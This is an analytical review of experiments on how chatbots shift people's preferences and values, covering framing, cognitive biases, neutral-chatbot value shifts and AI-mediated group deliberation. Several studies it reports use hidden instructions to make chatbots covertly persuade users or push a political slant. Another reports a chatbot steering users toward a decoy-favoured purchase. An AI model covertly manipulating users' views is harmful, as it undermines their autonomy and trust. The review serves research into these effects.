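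One chatbot favoured a decrease, one favoured an increase, and one was instructed to stay neutral. Both partisan chatbots were instructed to draw on fiscal conservatism without naming it. The one favouring a decrease was to talk about lower deficits, and the other about supporting essential spending and avoiding excessive cuts. Wise and colleagues also describe the study as being about pacifist framing, but neither prompt mentions pacifism.

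Average ratings fell by 0.44 points after the decrease chatbot and by 0.25 after the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 after the increase chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the increase chatbot raised ratings by 0.43 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations (p = 0.009), while the decrease chatbot lowered them by 0.19 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Looking only at changes within each group would lead to the opposite conclusion, that the decrease chatbot worked and the increase chatbot didn't, because only the fall of 0.44 was significant after correction for multiple tests.

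The neutral group's result is a little puzzling. By the paper's counts, 24 members raised their rating and 17 lowered it, so the average could have fallen only if the decreases were much larger than the increases. Any error in this result would also affect both comparisons.

The prompts in Wise and colleagues' study don't isolate framing, even though the paper concludes that framing alone is enough to change preferences. Both partisan prompts told the chatbot to "persuasively convince" the user to move the budget in a set direction, and participants didn't know this, which makes it covert persuasion. The two chatbots appealed to the same value, so that value can't explain why their users ended up with different preferences. The chatbots also raised different considerations. Participants who talked to the chatbot arguing for an increase mentioned jobs, new technology and secure trade routes,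 while those who talked to the one arguing for a decrease often mentioned schools and healthcare.

Testing the frame's effect would take at least two more chatbots, one that talks about thrift without arguing for an outcome and one that argues for an outcome without mentioning thrift. Participants also rated spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment, and the changes in these ratings didn't differ significantly between the three groups. This is weak evidence that the conversations didn't make thrift more important to people in general, since that would probably have affected these ratings too.

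### Did the chatbots backfire?

Wise and colleagues also report that chatbots whose position clashed with a person's politics often backfired, pushing the person further the other way. In their main example, they count 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the increase chatbot as having "backfired", though all 32 kept the same rating. One of them chose 5 before and after the conversation and wrote that their choice "hasn't changed at all". The researchers counted this as backfire because the person gave fuller reasons the second time.

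A chatbot backfires if it makes people move away from its position more than they otherwise would have, so it has to be compared with the neutral chatbot. Among liberals, whose politics the increase chatbot opposed, 11.3 percent (7 of 62) lowered their rating after using it, compared with 13.2 percent (9 of 68) after the neutral one. These figures show no backfire, although many liberals had started so near the bottom of the scale that they had little room to go lower. The increase chatbot moved a fair number of liberals toward its position, with 37 percent raising their rating, compared with 13 percent after the neutral one.

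The evidence for backfire among conservatives is slightly stronger. Twelve of the 35 who talked to the decrease chatbot raised their rating, compared with nine of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. A difference of three people in groups this small could easily arise by chance. The comments show that some people reacted against the chatbot, including one conservative who swore at it repeatedly, but not that such reactions changed the overall pattern of preferences.

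### Models with a political slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city mayor and split money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants made a first allocation, submitted it to a chatbot for feedback, discussed it in at least three messages and then made a final allocation. The chatbot was a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden text to each user message. Petrova (2025), in a news account of the study titled *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, quotes one example, an instruction to respond as a "radical left U.S. Democrat".

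Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal model gave 5.0 points more to education and 3.4 more to welfare, and took 6.6 points from public safety and 1.8 from veterans. These are changes from each group's first answer. Compared with the neutral model, only the Democrats' changes for education and veterans and the Republicans' changes for education and public safety were significant.

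In a second task, the same people gave opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. About 81 percent opened by asking what the subject was, so many of them were forming a view as they read. The conservative model made both Democrats and Republicans less supportive of policies that liberals usually favour. In both parties, the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high as with the neutral model.

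The liberal model raised support for those policies no more than the neutral model did. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction, leaving little room for more. A model without a planted slant can therefore still change opinions, so comparing a slanted model with it measures only the slant's additional effect.

It is hard to say how much of this was framing. Petrova reports that, in the budget conversations, the slanted models used persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority no more often than the neutral one. They differed in their themes, with the conservative model writing about security and protecting citizens and the liberal model about fairness and support for the vulnerable. This fits a framing explanation better than anything in Wise and colleagues' results does. But 48 percent of participants asked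 the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and all of them received feedback on their own budgets, so many may have just followed its advice. To separate framing from advice, the researchers would have to recommend the same budget to people in different terms.

Recognising the slant didn't seem to protect people from it. About half of those who talked to a slanted model identified it as biased afterwards, and they were swayed as much as the others. This is a correlation, since people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who noticed it may have had more heavily slanted conversations.

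### When a chatbot weakens a bias

The same ability to redescribe a problem could help users. A chatbot could point out that "25 saved" also means "75 dead", or ask someone with a job offer whether they would choose their current job if they didn't already have it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, tested chatbot help with several related biases in a study of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). None of the problems compared gain and loss wording, so the study provides only indirect evidence about framing.

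A control group had no chatbot. A second group could consult one, a third had to message it at least once before answering, and a fourth had to consult a version that asked reflective questions and was told not to give answers. The clearest changes came in the third group.

One problem concerned sunk costs, meaning money that can't be recovered. Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was available free at the library. In the control group, the share who stayed with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher if they had paid a £300 fee in advance than if they had paid a £30 deposit. Among people who had to consult the chatbot, the gap was 16 points. Part of the gap may not be a bias, because people who had paid only the deposit could avoid paying the remaining £270 by switching to the library.

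In another problem, a taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport. In the control group, the share of people who would take the less reliable route next time was 32 percentage points higher when the passenger had missed the flight than when the journey had gone well. With the chatbot, the difference was 10 points. The chatbot also greatly reduced the influence of an arbitrary number on guesses about how many babies are born each day in the United States. But that is a question of fact, so a chatbot can help by supplying the answer.

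Consulting the chatbot made participants more susceptible to a decoy. They chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription that cost $125 and so was plainly worse than the print and online one. The decoy reduced the share choosing the $59 subscription by 10 percentage points in the control group and by 30 percentage points among people who had to consult the chatbot.

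BIT's own trials of the chatbot suggest why. Without the decoy, the chatbot warned that the expensive option was there to distort the user's sense of price, and this warning favoured the cheap option. With the decoy, it correctly explained how the trick worked, but then recommended the expensive subscription as the most logical choice because it compared so well with the decoy. A user who trusted the explanation would have chosen the expensive subscription, as the decoy was meant to make them do.

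Dropout weakens all these results. In the control group, 94 percent finished, compared with 70 percent of those who had to send a message and 65 percent of those with the reflective version. Those who left differed from those who stayed. When BIT assumed that the missing people would have given the answers least favorable to its findings, some of the effects shrank sharply or reversed. That test is deliberately harsh, but the exact effect sizes still deserve little weight.

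The reflective chatbot didn't significantly reduce the sunk cost, taxi or number biases, but it made judgements more consistent in a moral dilemma about killing one person to save five. The gap between approving of pulling a lever and approving of pushing someone narrowed from about 71 points to 56. On the other problems, people seem to have benefited mainly from being told a good answer, and to have done worse when told a bad one. BIT then removed the chatbot and gave everyone two similar problems, about gym membership and a cinema ticket. The groups no longer differed significantly, so there was no sign that people had learned to spot the biases.

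## Conversations in which the chatbot takes no side

The Behavioural Insights Team told its reflective chatbot to ask questions and leave the answers to the user. Such a chatbot recommends nothing, but each reply still mentions some considerations and leaves out others. Wise and colleagues and Fisher and colleagues used neutral chatbots only for comparison, but people's answers also changed after talking to them. Rahman and colleagues tested whether a conversation with a neutral chatbot changes people's value priorities.

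### Schwartz's circle of values

The measure comes from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence means caring for people one is close to, and universalism means concern for everyone and for nature. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle by how compatible they are in a single decision. Defying authority, for example, fits both self-direction and stimulation but clashes with conformity, so the first two are neighbours and conformity is on the far side of the circle.

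The values shade into one another like colours, so researchers can divide the circle finely or coarsely. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided it into 19 values and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries. A coarser division has four groups:

- Openness to change: independence, novelty and pleasure
- Self-enhancement: achievement and power
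- Conservation: security, conformity and tradition
- Self-transcendence: benevolence and universalism

Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience both conflicts. Openness to change and self-enhancement have a personal focus, on outcomes for oneself, while conservation and self-transcendence have a social focus, on other people and institutions.

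The theory's questionnaire has 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each of the 19 values. An earlier version includes "Being very successful is important to him" and "It is important to him to follow rules even when no one is watching". Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and researchers infer their values from these ratings.

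Rahman and colleagues split the portraits into three sets of 19, so that they could measure values three times without showing anyone the same portrait twice. They then calculated a personal-focus score:

Personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each name stands for a person's average rating of the portraits in that group, and each weight is the number of portraits in the group. The score leaves out two portraits, on humility and on protecting one's public image, because each straddles two groups. A score of zero means the person gives personal and social values equal importance. For example, if someone's averages are 4.2 for openness, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4.1 for conservation and 4.9 for self-transcendence, the weighted average is 3.9 for personal values and 4.5 for social values, so the score is −0.6. If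 the self-enhancement average alone rises to 4.2, the score becomes −0.3.

The formula counts concern for one's own safety as social because it belongs to conservation, but Schwartz and colleagues place it on the personal side of the circle. This affects only one of the ten portraits on the social side.

### Three dilemmas and one conversation

The 200 participants, all US adults, went through three rounds. In each, they read a dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person facing it, and rated one set of portraits. The dilemmas came from 3,000 Reddit posts that *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matched to Schwartz's values. In one, a person could take a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked their current city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study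 law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a tenancy agreement two hours away, although he paid half the household's rent and did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability. The order of the dilemmas and portrait sets varied between participants.

Only the second round involved AI. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 50 people to each of ChatGPT (GPT-5.4), Claude (Sonnet 4.6) and Gemini (3 Flash), without telling them which model they had. The interface introduced the chatbot as a "thinking partner". Hidden instructions told it not to promote any value, recommend an action or settle the dilemma, and did not name any values. After the fixed opening message, people typed whatever they liked and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

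The other 50 read a text of about 350 words in the same window, under the same "thinking partner" label, but could not reply. The researchers made this text by merging the three models' restatements of the facts and considerations in the dilemma, so both groups read AI-written text about the same problem before giving their advice.

The researchers told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI. Participants answered a short questionnaire about their values at the start, but learned only at the end that the study measured changes in those values. Each round also used new portraits, so participants couldn't compare their ratings with earlier ones. Both precautions make it less likely that participants guessed what the researchers expected.

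### A shift that had gone by the next task

At first, all four groups leaned slightly towards social values, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second round, the averages of the three chatbot groups were above zero. Scores rose more in the chatbot groups than in the reading group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37), where d is the difference divided by 0.84, the standard deviation of the first-round scores. Each estimate has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so the shift is fairly secure, but the differences between the three chatbots are too small to rank them reliably.

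One task later, the chatbot groups' differences from the reading group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points. Between the second and third rounds, the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the reading group's rose by 0.11. The reading group's rise accounts for about a third of the narrowing. By then, both the chatbot groups and the reading group were more focused on personal values than at the start.

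Two explanations fit this timing. The conversation's effect may have worn off within minutes. Or perhaps advising on one dilemma after another gradually moves people towards personal values anyway, and the conversation moved them there sooner. The estimated effect in the third round is close to zero, but with the same margin of error, so a lasting effect of up to about 0.3 points is still possible.

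The experiment also does not show that anyone gave different advice, because Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action people recommended. A participant whose priorities shifted may still have told the job seeker to stay. In the portraits, participants answered questions about themselves, although the dilemma was someone else's. It is an open question how far people's priorities would shift during a conversation about their own job offer.

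### More ambition, not less concern for others

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the reading group. Self-enhancement makes up three sevenths of the personal side, so its rise contributes about 0.24 points to the score.

Scores for self-transcendence fell mainly because of centring, the practice of subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. In the chatbot groups, the average rating across all 19 portraits rose by 0.07 to 0.26 points, which lowered the centred scores. Average ratings of the self-transcendence portraits themselves fell by between 0.01 and 0.20 points. People described themselves as more interested in success and power, and as nearly as concerned for others as before.

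*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that centring is conventional in research on values but that some recent studies criticise it, and the paper reports its results both ways. In this experiment, centring does not change the main result, because the personal-focus score is one average minus another and subtracting the same number from both leaves the difference unchanged.

### The same direction without becoming more alike

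Rahman and colleagues also tested whether participants had become more alike as well as moving in the same direction, since a group can shift together without its members getting any closer to each other. They measured how far each person's four scores were from their group's average. Immediately after the conversation, they found no significant narrowing of these distances compared with the reading group.

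By the third round, the spread had fallen by 8 to 22 percent in the chatbot groups and risen by 12 percent in the reading group. The narrowing was in how strongly people distinguished between the values, not in which values they put first. Their written advice didn't become detectably more similar either. Some convergence is still possible, because with 50 people per group the experiment could reliably detect only changes in spread of about a quarter or more.

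People's opinions of the chatbot did little to predict who would shift. Participants rated it on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, and the average rating was above the midpoint on all seven. Together, the ratings explained 7.5 percent of the variation in the shift, which could be due to chance. An individual's change between two sets of 17 scored portraits is a noisy measure, so the analysis could have missed a modest link. Still, a user who finds a chatbot unremarkable can't conclude from this that their priorities have stayed the same.

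People's advice did reuse some words from their conversations with the chatbot. The share of distinct content words in a person's advice that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own conversation than for someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. People were not copying whole phrases, since the longest shared run averaged only about one and a half content words.

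Some of this overlap may have come from the participants. Chatbots usually reuse the user's words, so someone who mentions "resentment" may get a reply about resentment and then use the word in their advice. The comparison with another person's conversation can't distinguish such words from ones the chatbot introduced. People whose advice overlapped more with their conversation also didn't shift their values more, so the overlap is weak evidence of how the shift happened.

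### What else differed between the groups

The chatbot groups spent 12.4 to 13.7 minutes on the second round, typically nearly four minutes longer than the reading group, which spent 9.1. Some of the shift could therefore come from thinking about the dilemma for longer rather than from talking to a chatbot.

The experiment also had no human conversation partner for comparison. A friend who followed the same instructions might have moved people just as far in the same direction, in which case the effect would come from talking through a dilemma rather than from chatbots. Rahman and colleagues mention an experiment by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which neutral chats about unrelated subjects left moral judgements unchanged. This suggests that talking to a chatbot isn't enough by itself to change those judgements, but it doesn't show what a neutral conversation about the dilemma would do.

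It is also uncertain how neutral the chatbots were in practice. The researchers checked the replies' length and their similarity across participants, but those checks don't show whether a chatbot hinted at a recommendation or gave one side more space. Reply length doesn't seem to matter. Claude's typical first reply had 191 words and Gemini's had 87, but people who received more words did not shift further.

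### What the chatbot brings up

One possible cause is that the chatbot raised considerations that the reading group's text left out. If it asked people advising the 23-year-old about independence, savings and burnout, but only once about the sibling, they would have had more personal considerations in mind when they wrote their advice.

Participants rated power and achievement higher after talking to a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of this shift reflects the models' own leanings, since earlier studies found that commercial models express values typical of Western, individualistic societies. This explanation only partly fits the results of other tests of models' values. When Huang and colleagues gave ten models an earlier version of Schwartz's questionnaire, the models rated self-direction, universalism and benevolence highly, and power and achievement low. Value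 Compass, a project that tests the values of language models, found achievement in the middle and power near the bottom.

However, a model's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to what it brings up in conversation. Huang and colleagues also had the models choose between courses of action in the Reddit dilemmas, and the values behind those choices matched the questionnaire only weakly (a correlation of about 0.3). Different models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more. That could help explain why three companies' chatbots had such similar effects, though it doesn't explain why the effects favoured ambition.

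The dilemmas offer a simpler explanation. In all three, the personal interest belongs to the person at the centre, and the competing claims come from a partner or relatives. A chatbot that helps someone think about what is best for that person would tend to focus on the personal interest, even if it had no leaning. Researchers could test this with dilemmas in which a relative wants to be free of an obligation to the person asking for advice.

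### What stays in mind

People recall an idea more easily if they have just used it. Psychologists call this accessibility. While an idea is accessible, people tend to interpret new information in terms of it. This effect weakens as time passes or other things take the idea's place. *How Do Values Affect Behavior?* describes accessibility as one of three principles that connect values to what people do.

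*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes bringing a value to mind from making it more important to a person. A song or film can bring pleasure to mind for someone who doesn't normally care much about it. If a researcher asks about their values straight afterwards, they will probably rate pleasure higher than they otherwise would. The prompt doesn't have to name the value. In an experiment by Verplanken and Holland that the review describes, people unscrambled 20 sentences containing words about the environment, a task meant to bring universalism to mind.

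On the accessibility account, people still had careers and independence in mind when they reached the portraits because they had just discussed them for ten minutes, and a new dilemma then replaced those ideas. The difference faded quickly, which fits this account well. But accessibility and selection can both contribute, because what stays in mind depends on what the chatbot raised. The reading group had also just read about both sides of the dilemma, so accessibility alone doesn't explain why a conversation would make personal considerations more prominent than a text did.

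### Having to reply

People in the chatbot groups typically wrote five messages. Someone who asks three questions about salary may conclude that they care about money, or may have thought more about salary than someone who only reads about it.

Researchers had evidence before chatbots that reflection alone can change how people rate their values. Maio and Olson asked British students to list reasons why values such as helping others were or were not important to them, and the students' ratings of those values changed. Maio and Olson tested the explanation that people accept many widely shared values as truisms, without ever having worked out why, so even a brief attempt to find reasons can change how important the values seem. According to Russo and colleagues, listing reasons raised the importance of self-transcendence. Rahman and colleagues instead found a rise in self-enhancement, so if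 reflection was the cause, its effect must depend on what people reflect about.

A few extra groups would help separate these explanations. One group could read the full transcript of another participant's conversation without writing anything. If they shifted as much as people who talked to the chatbot, replying would not be necessary for the effect. A second group could spend the same time answering a fixed list of questions and get no response. A shift in that group would point towards reflection or extra time. A third group could talk to a chatbot that had to give equal space to each side. If the shift disappeared, selection would be the most likely cause. A fourth group could talk to a person who had the chatbot's instructions, which would show whether the effect depends on AI.

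Researchers would have to vary what happens between the conversation and the portraits to test whether the effect depends on what stays in mind. The third round changed both the subject and the time since the conversation, so either could explain its result. Researchers could instead have some people wait six minutes with nothing to read and give others a new dilemma immediately. If the shift lasted through the wait but not the dilemma, new material would be displacing it.

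### Deliberate attempts to change values

The shift is about as large as those psychologists have produced on purpose. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, from 14 articles, designed to change people's ratings of how important particular values were. Most reported a significant change, and the effects were generally small to medium.

Ye and Ng only showed ten pictures to 179 students in China who were familiar with both Chinese and Western culture. Ratings of personal values rose after Western pictures (d = 0.40), and ratings of social values rose after Chinese ones (d = 0.43). Like the neutral chatbots, the pictures promoted no position. The study had no group without pictures, so these figures may include changes that would have happened anyway.

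Other methods were more forceful. Maio and colleagues showed students an invented ranking of their peers' values and had them explain why their peers might rank the top value so highly. That value became more important to the students, and the values opposite it on the circle became less important, as expected. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv spent half an hour persuading students of the benefits of helping others, then had them write an essay to persuade someone else. Ratings of self-transcendence rose (d = 0.53), and a separate group of 58 students still showed an effect four weeks later (d = 0.43).

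The similar effect sizes are only weak evidence that neutral chatbots are surprisingly powerful, because the comparison is loose. The first of Arieli and colleagues' experiments had only 36 participants, and small studies that report significant results tend to exaggerate effects. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that failed experiments may have gone unpublished. More than half of the 25 experiments aimed only to raise self-transcendence, so few are directly comparable to a rise in self-enhancement. The outcomes also ranged from a rating of a single value, such as equality, to scores for a whole group of values.

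Experiments in the review also suggest that people's value ratings depend on the decision in front of them. Howes and Gifford asked people to rate environmental protection and economic gain in a scenario where the two conflicted, and the ratings varied with details such as how soon the profit or harm would come. Much of what the neutral chatbots changed may have been people's sense of which values applied to a particular problem, which then influenced how they described themselves a few minutes later.

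Over longer periods, values are hard to change. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* finds that, across 25 groups of adults, how people rank relative to one another on a value stays moderately to highly stable, even through major life changes. According to Russo and colleagues, a single prompt can occasionally cause lasting change, but gradual, repeated experience is more likely to do so. Someone who discusses personal decisions with a chatbot every week has that kind of experience. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study had only one conversation, in a session of about half an hour, so the results cannot show whether such shifts add up or whether people get used to them.

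## Reports of what another person wants

The neutral chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had no more information about the partner in the job dilemma than the participants did. Other chatbots may have information that the user lacks. They might tell the user that the partner would hate to move, that the user's mother would rather not have visitors, or that a colleague wants the later deadline.

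A third-party report like this can give the user a good reason to reverse a choice, but the reversal is hard to interpret. A user who then says "I'll stay" may no longer want the job, or may want it as much as before but now expect the move to make their partner miserable.

### A reversal without a change in taste

Suppose the user rates moving 7 out of 10 for themselves and staying 5. They also care how things turn out for their partner, and count each of the partner's points as half a point of their own:

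Total = own rating + ½ × partner's rating

At first, the user believes the partner would rate moving 5 and staying 6:

- Move: 7 + ½ × 5 = 9.5
- Stay: 5 + ½ × 6 = 8

The user plans to move. The chatbot then reports that the partner would rate moving 2 and staying 8:

- Move: 7 + ½ × 2 = 8
- Stay: 5 + ½ × 8 = 9

The user now chooses to stay, only because their belief about what the partner wants has changed. They still rate moving 7 and staying 5 for themselves, and they still give the partner's ratings half weight.

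Economists call such preferences other-regarding, because they cover other people's outcomes as well as one's own. The user is ranking pairs of outcomes, one for each person. Before the report, moving meant an outcome of 7 for the user and 5 for the partner. Afterwards, it meant 7 and 2. The user can rank the pairs as before and still choose differently, because moving now leads to a different pair.

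The reversal doesn't depend on adding the ratings. Someone who picks whichever option is better for the worse-off person would be undecided before the report, since the lower rating is 5 for both options. After the report they would stay, because the lower rating for moving falls to 2 and the lower rating for staying is still 5.

The calculation shows how strong a report must be to change the user's choice. The user gains 2 points by moving, so if they give the partner's preferences a weight of one half, they will stay only if the partner prefers staying by more than 4 points. The user had estimated that preference at 1 point, and the chatbot put it at 6. This report would switch the choice from moving to staying for anyone who gives the partner a weight between one third and 2. With a lower weight they would still move, and with a higher one they would already have planned to stay.

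The expected gap also depends on how much the user doubts the chatbot. If the user gives the report a probability p of being right, and otherwise keeps their old estimate, the expected gap is 1 + 5p, which exceeds 4 only if p is above 60 percent.

### Other explanations for the switch

The chatbot may have led the user to give the partner's ratings more weight, since several messages about the partner's feelings could bring the relationship to mind. If the user still thought those ratings were 5 and 6, the weight would have to rise from one half to more than 2 to reverse the choice, which is a lot to expect from a conversation. A smaller rise could be enough if the user's belief about the ratings also changed. A user who gives the report a 50 percent chance of being right expects a gap of 3.5 between the ratings, and would choose to stay if the weight were above about 0.57.

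The user may also want to look considerate to the partner, the chatbot or a researcher. Someone who would be happy to move for the job may find it awkward to say so once the partner's wish has been mentioned. Their stated preference has changed, but they might still choose the job if nobody were watching.

Even the user's ratings of their own outcome can change. If the partner once lived in the new city and disliked it, the user may expect to dislike it too. This is informational influence, because the user treats the partner's view as evidence. The user may also expect an unhappy partner to spoil the move for both of them, which lowers the user's own rating of 7 even though the user's tastes haven't changed.

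To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask users, before and after the report, to rate how good each option would be for themselves (leaving the partner's feelings aside), estimate how the partner would rate it, and choose an option. If users' own ratings hold steady while their estimates of the partner's ratings change, a new belief about the partner is the most likely cause of any change in choice.

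A second decision could reveal a change in the weight the user gives the partner's wishes. Suppose the user rates two holidays 7 and 5, and already knows that the partner rates them 3 and 6. If the user gives the partner's ratings half the weight of their own, the first holiday wins by 8.5 to 8. If that weight has risen above two thirds, the user picks the second. The report about the job contained no news about holidays, so a new belief about the partner's wishes couldn't easily explain the switch.

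Researchers could also give some users the same wish in a plain note from the partner. If just as many people switch, the wish is probably responsible. If more people switch when the chatbot relays it, they may be responding to its wording or going along with the chatbot. Researchers could also let some users answer where neither the partner nor the chatbot can see, to test whether they wanted to look considerate.

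Finally, the chatbot could withdraw the report, for example by saying it had confused two people. Users who switched because of a new belief should choose to move again, while those who had come to like the job less probably wouldn't. Withdrawal is a poor test of whether users had started giving their partner's ratings more weight, because once those ratings are back at 5 and 6, even a user whose weight had doubled to 1 would move. Some people might also stay because they don't like changing their minds twice, and others would reverse by chance. The test therefore needs one comparison group whose report isn't withdrawn and another that never gets a report.

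### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people change their choices after a chatbot tells them what a particular partner, relative or colleague wants. It is therefore unknown how often such reports reverse choices, or which of these explanations is most common.

Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Each partner could privately rate two prizes the couple would share, such as a meal and a concert, and choose one. The chatbot could then tell each partner the other's real ratings before a final choice, so no one would be deceived. Other couples could exchange their ratings in a note instead.

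The nearest evidence comes from groups, mostly of strangers, in which an AI passes on members' views or combines them.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that writes statements a whole group can accept. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

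British participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and returned the top statements. Members, who never talked to each other directly, then ranked those statements themselves, privately criticised the winner, and ranked a revised set.

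Participants rated their own positions before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Across three sets of participants (1,692 people), the score rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides can move a five-person group's score by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions.

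A further 372 people read and rated each other's opinions directly. This resembles the plain-note test, because no AI mediated what they saw. Their agreement score didn't change, which suggests that the group statements had an effect that the raw opinions didn't.

The comparison is limited because Tessler and colleagues recruited the 372 people separately instead of randomly assigning participants to have a mediator or not. Those 372 people also read several separate opinions instead of one statement of common ground. The others may have changed their views because they had a compromise to consider, whoever wrote it. An exploratory analysis of another experiment, in which human mediators competed with the machine, supports this explanation. Views converged similarly in the rounds where the human's statement won.

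The participants were also judging public policies, where someone else's opinion matters mainly as an argument or as evidence. But a partner's wish to stay in the city gives the user a reason to stay even if the user thinks the partner is wrong about the city.

People reported no change of view in 60 percent of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30 percent. Support for the majority side grew more often than support for the minority side, but people didn't move further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw favored it.

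Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that separate groups had moved in the same direction. For example, the share who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent. A slant in the model could cause this, but they found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction groups moved.

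### Dividing money between charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put AI facilitators into live discussions about real donations. In each of three rounds, the members of a three-person group individually divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and then individually divided it again. 879 people completed one of two studies. The first compared three AI models. The second, with 675 people, compared a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that asked questions when it detected problems such as hasty agreement, and no facilitator.

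The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but the typical group ended at the top of the scale, which left little room for an increase. They did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the main cause was the facilitators' restating of members' proposals, including unusual ones. Restating could turn one person's suggestion into a starting point for everybody.

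A restated proposal is a simple third-party report, since it tells the group what one member wants. But members may have followed it for another reason. The researchers had told participants that groups that agreed more would have more say over the $7,200 donation. This gave members an incentive to settle on whatever split the facilitator had just repeated, even if none of them liked it best. If they followed it for that reason, the allocations changed without anyone valuing the charities differently.

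Restating also doesn't easily explain why the shift was larger under the questioning facilitator, whose main job wasn't to summarise. Parisi and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and it covered nine charities, so the largest shift probably overstates the true effect. Members of the same group also gave nearly identical answers by the end, so if the significance test treated those answers as independent, it made the result look more certain than it was.

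Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, but they contributed about as unequally as they did without one. The summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the three participants combined (128). Parisi and colleagues also say that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, although their main results report which format people preferred, not a trust score. People can like how a facilitator handles their views without noticing that it has changed the outcome.

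### When the AI hides whose wish it is

In the job example, the user gives weight to the wish because it is their partner's. Research on AI support for outnumbered group members suggests what can happen when people don't know whose wish they are hearing.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), 48 people in 12 groups of four chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. Three members of each group played seniors, whose instructions favoured a safe option. The fourth played a junior, whose instructions favoured a bolder one and whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. In one of the two tasks, an AI argued against the majority about once every eight messages. The juniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the AI took part, but they didn't feel significantly safer about disagreeing. The AI made its own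 arguments rather than reporting what the junior wanted.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI that actually relayed a person's views. The study had 96 people in 24 groups, and matching figures suggest that these include the 48 people from the earlier study. In the other 12 groups, the junior could privately message the AI, which reworded the messages and posted them as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know this. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, had proposed the design so that groups would consider an idea without judging it by the status of the person behind it.

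The relay seems to have made things worse for the juniors. They rated their psychological safety about 1.4 points lower on a seven-point scale than in a discussion without AI, and they felt more marginalised. Only 12 juniors used the relay, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The interviews suggest it happened because some seniors dismissed what the AI said. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior had expected the AI to get the idea more recognition, and felt intimidated when it didn't.

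*Voice for the Voiceless*, an earlier draft of the study, reports that the seniors' safe option won in 79 percent of groups on one task and 83 percent on the other. These figures combine discussions with and without AI. The researchers asked for individual preferences only after both tasks, so nobody can tell whether a relayed message changed a senior's mind.

Hiding the source of a wish may therefore remove the main reason to act on it. A user who would give up a job because their partner wanted them to doesn't have that reason if the chatbot says only that moving can be hard on a relationship.

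### How strongly the other person wants it

In the job example, "Your partner would rather stay" is true under both the user's original estimate and the chatbot's report. But the choice depends on how strongly the partner prefers staying, which a paraphrase can easily overstate or understate.

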